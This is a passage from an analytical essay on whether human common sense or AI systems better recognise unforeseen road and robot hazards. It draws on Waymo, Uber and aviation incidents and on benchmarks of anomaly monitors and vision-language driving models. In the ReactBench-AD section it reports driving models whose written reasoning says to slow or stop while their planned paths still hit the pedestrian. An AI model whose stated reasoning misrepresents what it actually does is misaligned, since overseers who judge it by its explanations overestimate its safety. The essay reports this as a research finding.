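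This procedure tests how well a driver reacts after the child appears. The usual objection is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, with vehicles double-parked along the street. Waymo's model did not represent such a driver. By Waymo's own figure, the modelled driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, so it must have been travelling at least that fast when the child came into view.

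A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car and the imaginary driver both approach at 17 mph and brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared, and the driver takes one second to respond. If the driver hits the child at 14 mph, the child appeared about 9 metres ahead. If the car hits the child at 6 mph over the same distance, it responded after about 0.7 seconds. The table uses these response times and changes only the approach speed.

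| Approach speed | Attentive human, responding after 1 s | Waymo's car, responding after 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 14 mph | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits the child at about 8 mph | Stops with about 1 m to spare |
| 13 mph | Stops with about 0.7 m to spare | Stops with about 2.4 m to spare |
| 10 mph | Stops with about 3 m to spare | Stops with about 4.4 m to spare |

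On these assumptions, the car's advantage comes entirely from responding about 0.3 seconds sooner, and a person could have made up for it by approaching at 13 mph. The car itself needed only another half metre to stop, so approaching 1 or 2 mph slower would have been enough. Other plausible response times change the distances but lead to much the same conclusion. The table is only a guide, because the real braking would not have been constant.

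Waymo could fairly answer that most people would not have slowed to 13 mph. The car was already well below 25 mph, the usual limit near Californian schools when children are present. A driver who kept to that limit and took one second to react would have covered 11 metres before braking, and so would have hit the child at full speed. The simulator studies by Pradhan, Crundall and their colleagues also give little reason to expect typical drivers to look for a hidden pedestrian, or to slow down if they do look.

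So the car probably did better than a typical driver and worse than a very careful one. The popular claim about common sense depends on the careful driver, who responds to signs of danger before a hazard appears. Waymo's comparison leaves out that ability, but NHTSA's investigation covers it by examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating, according to The Straits Times.

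Even if the car should have been going slower, the child was a foreseeable hazard. A school's location is on the map and its hours are public, and a car that can detect an SUV can detect that it is double-parked. An engineer could combine these facts into a rule that limits the car to 10 mph on such a street at such a time. Compared with driving at 17 mph, that would add about 18 seconds over 200 metres. Somebody has to decide that the delay is worth it, but they can do so months before a child runs into the road.

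## Operating records of human interventions

Before Waymo operated cars without a driver, trained test drivers sat behind the wheel and took over whenever they thought they should. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) estimated what would have happened if those drivers had not taken over. The researchers worked for Waymo, so they could replay each takeover from the car's own recordings.

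### Collisions that test drivers prevented

The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019. After each takeover, the researchers fed the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data into the software it had been running, and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they also modelled how that person would have reacted. Without this step, a simulated car that slowed down would often seem to be hit from behind, because the driver behind it had no reason to brake in the recording.

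The researchers found that 27 takeovers prevented a contact and two more made a real collision milder. Another 19 contacts happened with a test driver on board, so the drivers prevented 27 out of 46, or 59%. In at least 13 of those 19, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a supervisor can do little about. Most of the 29 simulated contacts were minor, and the researchers expected 16 to injure nobody and five to set off an airbag.

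The test drivers mostly dealt with familiar bad driving. In the strangest case, late at night, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car in the car's own lane. In simulation, the car braked to a complete stop but the other vehicle still hit it at 29 mph, so the test driver presumably steered out of the way. In four other cases, somebody tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its indicator on. An engineer could include all these hazards in a model. The results therefore show that supervisors can make up for a machine's weaknesses in ordinary traffic, but provide little evidence about hazards that nobody foresaw.

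The method would also miss many strange hazards, because it counts only contacts. If a test driver stopped the car from entering a street that residents had closed with wheelie bins, the simulated car might have driven through the gap without touching anything, and the takeover would count as preventing nothing. More than 99.9% of takeovers were counted this way. That implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or one every 226 miles, though only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. We can't tell how many of the others were wise decisions about an odd scene and how many were false alarms.

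Schwall and colleagues describe their simulations as informative but not definitive, and another model of human reactions might produce a different number. Still, these supervisors, who were trained for the job and paid to expect trouble, clearly did better than the Volvo employees who watched their car drive into a garbage bag.

### Malfunctions on flights that land normally

Airlines have relied on people supervising automation for much longer. A joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents and normal flights for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce safety risks, that the aviation system is designed to depend on this, and that crews successfully manage equipment malfunctions as part of normal operations. An often-quoted figure from its work is that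 crews deal with a malfunction on about one normal flight in five. This figure includes many minor malfunctions, so it overstates how often a flight would crash without pilots.

The group was less confident about malfunctions that have no checklist, or one that only partly applies. It warned that crews may respond less well if they don't understand the system or the state of the aircraft, and it recommended new guidance for such cases. These malfunctions are the closest cockpit equivalent to an out-of-model hazard. The group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, as supervisors did in the driving experiments.

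*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), argues that nobody can judge the effect of removing pilots without knowing how often they prevent accidents, and that airlines and regulators rarely collect this information. The report is responding to people who argue for reducing the pilot's role because accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, a statistic much like the 94% for road crashes.

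They looked for it in interviews with pilots and air traffic controllers, and in flight recordings. In one recording, an aircraft was likely to be flying too fast when it reached 1,000 feet, but the crew reset the selected speed in time. In another, the crew slowed their descent. Recordings like these can show that a crew acted early but not why, so the researchers say interviews are also needed. Someone studying common sense would have to ask the pilots whether they had noticed a subtle clue or were following a habit.

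### A landing without a checklist

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. They had no checklist for this failure because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure.

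The crew steered with the two remaining engines, one under each wing. Running the right engine harder than the left pushed the nose to the left and helped raise the right wing. Because the engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity, adding power to both tended to lift the nose, and reducing power lowered it. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City about 45 minutes after the failure. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

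This is good evidence that people can use what they know in a situation missing from the designers' model. But the crew relied on knowing how engine thrust moves an aircraft, which pilots learn in training and most adults don't know. The crew also had 45 minutes to experiment and colleagues to consult, which a driver who sees a ball roll into the road does not have.

Most crews might not have managed it. Federal investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and concluded that airline crews could not be taught to land safely in that condition. In 1985, a Japan Airlines 747 also lost all its hydraulics and most of its tail fin. The crew used engine power to keep flying for about half an hour before the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 520 people. In 2003, after a missile hit a cargo Airbus over Baghdad, its crew landed safely using only the engines for control.

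### Why records omit most of the accidents that people prevent

Holbrook and colleagues explain the problem with a story from the Second World War. A team planning to add armour to Allied aircraft mapped the bullet holes on those that came back, and at first assumed the areas with the most holes needed protection. The statistician Abraham Wald argued for armouring the areas without holes, because aircraft hit there had not returned.

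Accident files have the opposite gap because, like the road survey behind the 94% figure, they omit the cases that ended well. Nobody has to file a report when a pilot notices a problem early and deals with it. The people Holbrook and colleagues interviewed also saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, and so not worth reporting. Famous rescues get recorded, but only because they succeeded after things had gone badly wrong.

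Suppose, using invented figures, that crews face 1,000 unfamiliar failures. They handle 950 uneventfully, save the aircraft in 10 dramatic rescues and crash in the other 40. A researcher would conclude that crews always succeed after studying only the rescues, or that they always fail after studying only the crashes. Combining the two groups would give a success rate of 20%, when the true rate is 96%.

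Waymo simulated what would have happened on the road without each human takeover. This is one way to count the otherwise hidden cases in which a takeover prevented harm, but it requires detailed recordings and a definition of the harm to look for.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary federal report, describes a January 2026 incident in which a driverless Waymo car asked a person for help recognising a hazard and received the wrong answer.

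At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms, the folding signs that tell traffic to stop, were extended. It was a clear morning, in daylight, and the road was dry. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop.

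The empty Waymo car, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent replied, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. The agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles, including one Waymo car, passed the bus without a crash.

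The preliminary report does not establish what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer or why the answer was wrong. The three westbound vehicles drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the car's cameras. Flashing lights can also appear to be off in a still image. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), Waymo and the school district have been running tests with buses to better understand their lighting patterns. The article's headline overstates the NTSB's findings, because the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

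The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also asked the agent to identify something rather than to decide what the car should do. Almost any adult knows why traffic stops for a school bus, but an agent checking whether a light is on has little reason to think about children crossing the road. An agent asked "Could children be getting on or off?" might have looked for them.

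The car asked because its software had not settled the matter, so we can't simply conclude that the machine was right and the person was wrong. We also don't know whether it would have kept waiting if nobody had answered. The other five drivers count more clearly against common sense. They presumably knew what a school bus was, and at least the first four were not copying the Waymo car when they drove past. They may not have noticed the signals, may not have known that the law applied to them, or may not have wanted to wait.

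### A faulty rule and a disputed fix

The agent's answer does not explain Waymo's other school-bus incidents. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of a software fault (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car could stop for a bus and then drive past to let it through, because the software had classified the car as blocking the bus.

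An adult would know that a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move. Waymo's software had variables for the bus, its lights and its stop arm, but its predictions were wrong, and a rule about courtesy overrode a rule about children. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025.

The fault can't account for every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, months before the update. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one on 22 September, in which a car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove round the front of it close to students who were getting off. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by early December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after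 its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter, which says one car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road".

The district had asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused. The January incident happened during the morning period, so agreeing to the request would have prevented it without anybody having to recognise a bus. It would also have taken the cars off the road for over eight hours a day. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid buses.

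In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

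### Are human drivers worse around school buses?

Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it praised the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers "from 10,000+ a year", so the current number should be lower than that. Waymo's cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin by the time the NTSB began its investigation in January.

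Comparing the totals is misleading because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. If people still committed 10,000 violations a year, they would commit about 5,000 in half a school year, compared with Waymo's 24. The two rates would be equal if about one in 200 vehicles that met a stopped bus belonged to Waymo. If the share was one in 2,000, Waymo's rate would be ten times the human rate. Koopman roughly estimates that it may be about that high. If people now commit fewer than 10,000 violations a year, Waymo's rate would be even higher relative to theirs.

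Both counts in Austin draw on the cameras on the district's buses. In Atlanta, as Koopman points out, reports about robotaxis depend on witnesses. A city without cameras might therefore appear to have fewer violations because nobody was recording them.

### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, which quotes the federal investigation.

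Herzberg was not at a crossing, and the NTSB found that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Rappler). The software kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, explains that each change reset the tracking system, so the software lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. This was an out-of-model hazard for the software, but any adult who saw a woman pushing a bicycle across the road would have understood what she was doing.

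About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's developers had disabled hard emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car, travelling at 40 mph, only began to slow gradually. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off while the computer was driving. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 10 mph. Uber had reduced false alarms by relying on the safety driver to handle emergencies.

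The safety driver was not watching the road. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The software alerted her about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 50 metres to stop from 40 mph, and the car covered that distance in the last 2.8 seconds before the impact. To stop in time, an attentive driver would therefore have had to notice Herzberg by then. It was night, but the road had street lights.

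The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticises Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, or at least noticed that the driver was looking at a screen.

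Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had collected enough information, and the engineers could have written software to use it before anyone died. That makes jaywalking a poor example of a hazard that only people can recognise, though it doesn't excuse relying on a supervisor until the software was revised.

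### What people could see, and how long they had

The table compares these cases by the person's job, view and available time.

| Case | Job | View of the scene | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo test drivers, 2019 | Supervisor | Direct | Usually seconds | Prevented 27 contacts |
| United 232, 1989 | Pilot | Direct, with instruments | About 45 minutes | 184 of 296 people survived |
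| Austin, 2026 | Remote adviser | Not yet established | Not yet established, but the car had stopped | Wrong answer |
| Tempe, 2018 | Supervisor | Direct, but looking at a screen | 5.6 seconds from the software's first detection | Responded too late |

Specialised knowledge was essential on United 232, but it doesn't explain the difference between the other cases. The safety driver in Tempe surely knew what a pedestrian was but didn't look. The agent in Michigan presumably knew what a school bus was but either couldn't see the signals or misinterpreted them.

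More time did not guarantee a better decision either. A remote agent can advise a stationary car without facing an imminent crash, whereas the test drivers often had only moments to act. But the test drivers could see the whole street and had watched the situation develop. An agent who joins after the car has stopped has to work out what is happening from the information the company sends, and may feel pressure to clear the road quickly.

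Companies could measure how well their remote agents do this job by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal work, including stopped buses with their signals on and parked buses with their signals off. The error rate on each would show how often agents miss a hazard and how often they hold up a car unnecessarily. Repeating the test with a wider view or a differently worded question would show which errors come from the agent and which from the way the company asks for help.

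## Tests of common-sense hazard recognition in AI models

Researchers already test AI models on scenes with known answers, and companies could test their remote agents in a similar way. The results suggest that AI models now also have broad knowledge of everyday dangers. In a 2025 test, leading models picked the most likely injury in more than nine out of ten written scenes, but they were less accurate with videos. In a 2026 test of driving models, two usually recognised a pedestrian in the road and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but most of their planned paths still hit the pedestrian.

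A machine has two main ways to notice that a scene falls outside its designers' model. It can flag inputs unlike its training data, or it can use a model trained on human language and images to judge whether the scene makes sense.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection takes the first approach. It is attractive because nobody has to name the hazard in advance. A detector learns what ordinary inputs look like, scores each new input by how much it differs from them, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

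Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested whether such alarms come early enough to make a reinforcement-learning agent safer. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 trials. They then changed one thing at a time, doubling the box's dimensions, making it 20 times heavier, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the edge of the table or setting it sliding. Depending on the change, dangerous drops occurred in 12 to 68 of 100 trials.

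All three detectors did well on the usual measure, rating an altered input as stranger than an ordinary one about 90% of the time. Haider and colleagues then checked whether the detectors raised the alarm early enough for the arm to prevent the drop by holding still. On average, the detectors did so in only 52% to 65% of the cases where holding still would have worked, and their false-positive rates averaged 81% to 85%.

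These false alarms followed real changes, but the changes were often harmless. For instance, the arm still delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 trials. Alarms can also come late. The detectors received only positions and movements, so the heavy box seemed normal until the arm tried to move it, and the detectors caught just 10% to 43% of the preventable drops in time.

An alarm is also useful only if the response to it prevents the harm. Holding still could have prevented 51 of the 52 dangerous drops with the large box, but only 27 of the 68 with the sliding one.

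### Asking a language model whether a scene makes sense

Some odd scenes consist entirely of familiar things. In one real case, a Tesla kept detecting traffic lights because a truck on the road was carrying some. They really were traffic lights, so no single part of the system had made an obvious mistake. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, built a monitor for such cases, which works in three steps:

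1. Twice a second, an object detector lists what it finds in the camera image, with some context, such as whether an object is near the road or on a billboard.
2. Software puts the list into a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning about each object.
3. A language model decides whether anything in the scene could make the car behave unsafely.

The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator with trucks carrying traffic lights, billboards showing stop signs, and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat. They compared it with two out-of-distribution detectors. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and the other measures how unusual the image looks. A second experiment tested whether the monitors could detect when the object detector had made a mistake.

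| Monitor | Odd scenes caught | False alarms | Object-detector mistakes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Uncertainty (SCOD) | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Unusual appearance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model was best at odd combinations and nearly useless at catching perception errors, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted an odd scene as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view, but counted false alarms image by image. A monitor that flagged 22% of images at random would also catch about 92% of the odd scenes that stayed in view for five seconds. The appearance-based detector had almost the same false-alarm rate but caught only 48% under the same rule, which suggests that the language model's flags were not simply random.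 Still, at two images a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, and the rate was 46% at ordinary traffic lights.

Many of the mistakes occurred because the object detector reported objects that were not there. For example, it sometimes reported a nonexistent billboard and so described a real stop sign as a picture of a stop sign. When the researchers gave the language model perfect descriptions instead, it identified every odd scene and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

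They also compared the language model with human judgement, using a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. In some trials they added a confusing object, such as a spatula with a square purple head that looked like a purple block. The human judgement flagged all 250 confusing objects and none of 250 harmless ones, while the language model flagged 86% of the confusing objects and 16% of the harmless ones. One of the model's misses depended on the wording of the description. It found no risk of confusing a "light brown" hat with an orange bowl, because light brown and orange are different colours, although the two objects looked alike.

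### Giving a slow model time to answer

A language model may respond too slowly for a moving vehicle. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by pairing a slow model with a fast one. The fast model turns each observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful trips. If none is similar enough, the fast model raises an alarm and the slower, larger language model starts to reason about the scene.

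Meanwhile, the control software keeps several fallback plans open, such as landing a delivery drone in a field or in a car park. The drone generally slows down so that it can still reach either place when the larger model's answer arrives. That answer either selects a fallback or lets the trip continue.

In written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones when instructed to reason step by step. When it had to answer immediately, it did so in 65% and 6%. The share of dangerous cases it missed was therefore about three times as high without step-by-step reasoning, at 35% compared with 11%.

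In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone's planning method always got it to the landing site that the language model had chosen, while an earlier method that ignored the delay did so in 23%. But the simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In timings for a real drone, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason step by step, and the weaker GPT-3.5 took three. At 30 mph, a car covers about 250 metres in 19 seconds and 40 metres in three. Current models and hardware are faster, but a more careful answer still tends to take longer.

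### Newer models on written scenes and videos

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which tests whether AI models understand physical danger. Many of its scenes are based on US hospital records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must choose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 92.3% on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

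This is good evidence that models can learn the kind of knowledge that people have but never list. It is weaker evidence about hazards that are new to everyone, because each scene is based on a past injury and the models may have read about similar ones.

Models scored lower on tasks that were closer to taking action. The best models were right 74% of the time when judging whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, but the researchers had used it to help create the scenes, which may have favoured it.

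The models also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second of the right answer in 56% of the videos. At 30 mph, a car travels 10 metres in 0.75 seconds. There is no human score for comparison because people supplied the right answers. Five people judged each video, and the researchers discarded videos for which the five timings differed too much, so the test leaves out the scenes that people found hardest to judge.

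Another part of the benchmark gives the model a robot's physical limits, such as how much each arm can lift, and asks it to point to objects the robot can handle safely. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and the leading models had most trouble with the shape and type of the gripper. Jindal and colleagues trained other models to reason about such limits, and these beat all the leading ones, so at least part of the problem was a lack of suitable training. Dreyfus might have expected the leading models to struggle, because he doubted that a machine without a human body would generalise as people do.

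These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

### Comparisons with people on road scenes

Small models do much worse on unfamiliar roads. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small vision-language models that anyone can download on 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a picture contained a major hazard 88.0% to 89.2% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" would have done as well, because 89.0% of the pictures contained one.

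The models also had to decide whether each danger was immediate or latent, meaning that it might develop later. They were right in only 1.6% to 12.4% of cases, whereas always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. Scores below chance suggest that the models understood the categories differently from the annotators. The labels are also open to dispute, because four students each labelled a quarter of the pictures before two of them reviewed the whole set. These problems do not easily explain why the model with the best overall score for judging severity recognised none of the 58 most severe hazards.

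*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested models and people on fairly basic questions about short driving sequences. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57%, close to the human baseline of 62.5%. The best human score was 65% when the images were shown as an animation and 56% when they were shown as a collage, a larger difference than the gap between the model and the human baseline.

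*Robusto-2*, the benchmark of street scenes in Lima and New York, measures how closely models' answers resemble people's. On factual questions, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The models agreed with people less on ratings, such as how cluttered a street looked, and on reasoning, such as the chance of an imminent crash. This suggests that models judge danger differently from people even when they see the same things. Agreement is a limited standard, however, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

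COOOL, described in *2COOOL* (2025), is the main collection of videos of very unusual hazards. It contains over 200 dashcam clips of things like kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. One of its tasks, according to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), is to find the exact moment when the driver reacted. This task judges models against the driver's reaction, even if the driver reacted late.

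COOOL's clips are full of hazards, so they are a poor test of false alarms. *Vision and Language* (2026) therefore adds ordinary driving until about half of the images contain a hazard. This is an improvement, but hazards are far rarer on real roads. If a monitor caught 95% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, 95% of its alarms would be right in a test set with equal numbers of each. If only one image in 10,000 showed a hazard, about one alarm in 530 would be right.

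### Driving models that see the pedestrian and keep going

A driving model has to turn what it recognises into a path for the car. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing real driving scenes so that a pedestrian or a stationary car blocked the way. The object was where the car would otherwise have been half a second to two seconds later. Six driving models planned a path for each scene with and without the object, so any difference between the two plans had to come from the object. The object was easy to see, since a standard object detector found it in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

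For four of the models, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by less than six percentage points at best. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which write out their reasoning before they plan a path, did better. But even in the most favourable case, a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe.

The models' written reasoning usually identified the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop correctly, but the planned path didn't slow the car enough. Even when the researchers explicitly instructed the models to stop immediately, most of the plans ended in a collision. Anyone who judged these models by their explanations would greatly overestimate their safety.

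The models also had trouble with stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to expect a car ahead to be moving.

The test has no human baseline, and people would fail some of it too. The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. A surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop for an object two seconds ahead only at speeds below about 25 km/h. With less than 1.5 seconds of warning, the driver would reach the object before starting to brake. But an attentive driver would normally have seen a standing pedestrian much earlier. The test also covers only one four-second plan, while a real car keeps updating its plan and might brake harder a moment later.

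The problem grew worse as one of the six models, ReCogDrive, received more training for ordinary driving. Over three stages of training, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while the benefit at low speeds of seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The stages differed in other ways as well, but the pattern matches Lehman and colleagues' warning that optimising for known conditions weakens the response to rare ones.

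A little extra training helped a great deal. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the path planner in the second-stage version of ReCogDrive, leaving the part that interprets images unchanged. The training scenes included pedestrians and cars in the vehicle's path, which called for hard braking, and the same objects off to the side, which did not.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cars in the path: gain in safe plans from seeing them | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
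| Animals in the path: gain in safe plans from seeing them | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles in the path: share of safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving: overall score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The extra training included no animals, so the model had learned something more general than a list of objects to brake for. False alarms seem to have stayed rare. In the unedited scenes, the retrained model's planned travel distance was at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases.

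Theodoridis and colleagues conclude from this that although strange scenes are endless, they call for only a few responses, such as emergency braking, so engineers can teach the responses and rely on a model's general knowledge to recognise the scenes. This seriously challenges the argument from the endless list of hazards. It is most convincing for solid objects in the lane, which are also the hazards that a shield can handle without identifying them. The experiment did not test a hand-lettered sign, a police traffic break or a ball.

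Household robots show a similar gap between recognising danger and acting on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the SafeAgentBench benchmark, in which agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost nothing. In a third, IS-Bench, agents instructed to reason about safety acted more safely but completed fewer tasks. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no questions do not adequately test safe decisions, and they include 540 tasks that unfold over time.

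### Letting a model add rules to a shield

A vision-language model could supply a variable that a shield's designers left out. It might mark an odd object as an obstacle, report that a street is closed, or suggest new rules for engineers to check before the car goes out. The shield would then use this information to work out which actions are safe.

Using a language model to suggest rules in advance avoids the problem of delay. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a technique that engineers could adapt to do this. Researchers give a language model a safety question with a yes-or-no answer, then ask it to add a detail that reverses the answer. If engineers asked what would make it unsafe to drive through a clear junction, a model might well suggest that residents had closed the road. The engineers would then have time to decide whether to add a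 rule about closed roads to the shield.

A model that adds information during the journey has to be both right and quick. Sinha and colleagues built a drone that uses a controller rather than a shield. They prove that the drone will always stay within its limits on position and movement, always have at least one fallback available, and reach whichever fallback the language model chooses. The proof assumes that the drone starts with a workable fallback, that the equations for its motion are correct, and that the language model answers within the time limit.

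The proof does not cover the language model's hazard assessments. If the model classifies a burning rooftop as harmless, the drone can land on it without breaking any of its formal limits. If the fast detector never raises an alarm, the language model doesn't assess the rooftop.

A rule added while a car is moving may also come too late, because a shield can keep the car out of danger only if the car can still avoid it when the rule takes effect. If the monitor takes three seconds to detect that the street is closed, a car moving at 30 mph travels 40 metres in that time and then needs another 13 metres to stop. The monitor would therefore need an image taken at least 53 metres from the bins and the plank, unless the car had already slowed down because the scene looked odd.

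Some designs treat the model's warnings as penalties instead of rules, so the robot prefers to avoid a suspicious area but may cross it if the alternative is bad enough. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) criticises such systems for making robots take detours round objects that look dangerous but pose no threat to them. Penalties limit the damage from false alarms, but only a strict rule can guarantee that the robot will stay out of the area, and under such a rule every false alarm keeps the robot out of somewhere safe.

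The invented junction shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. As before, 1% of approaches are closed, the risk of proceeding is 20% at a closure and 1.8% elsewhere, and the shield's risk limit is 5%. Suppose the car has a monitor about as accurate as GPT-4 was with the air taxi, which flags 90% of closures and 10% of ordinary approaches. In 10,000 approaches, it will flag 90 closures and 990 ordinary approaches.

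Engineers could set the shield to treat every flag as fact. The car would then stop at 90 of the 100 closures, but it would make 11 needless stops for each correct one. Or they could set the shield to treat each flag as evidence and calculate the risk. Of the 1,080 flags, 90 (8.3%) are correct, so the risk of proceeding after a flag is about 3.3%. That is below the threshold, so the shield would permit the car to drive through every closure, just as it did without the monitor. Under this second approach, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 4.3% for a flag to change the shield's decision.

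| How the shield uses the monitor | Stops at closures (out of 100) | Needless stops (out of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 |
| Treats flags as facts, 10% false alarms | 90 | 990 |
| Treats flags as evidence, 10% false alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Treats flags as evidence, 4% false alarms | 90 | 396 |

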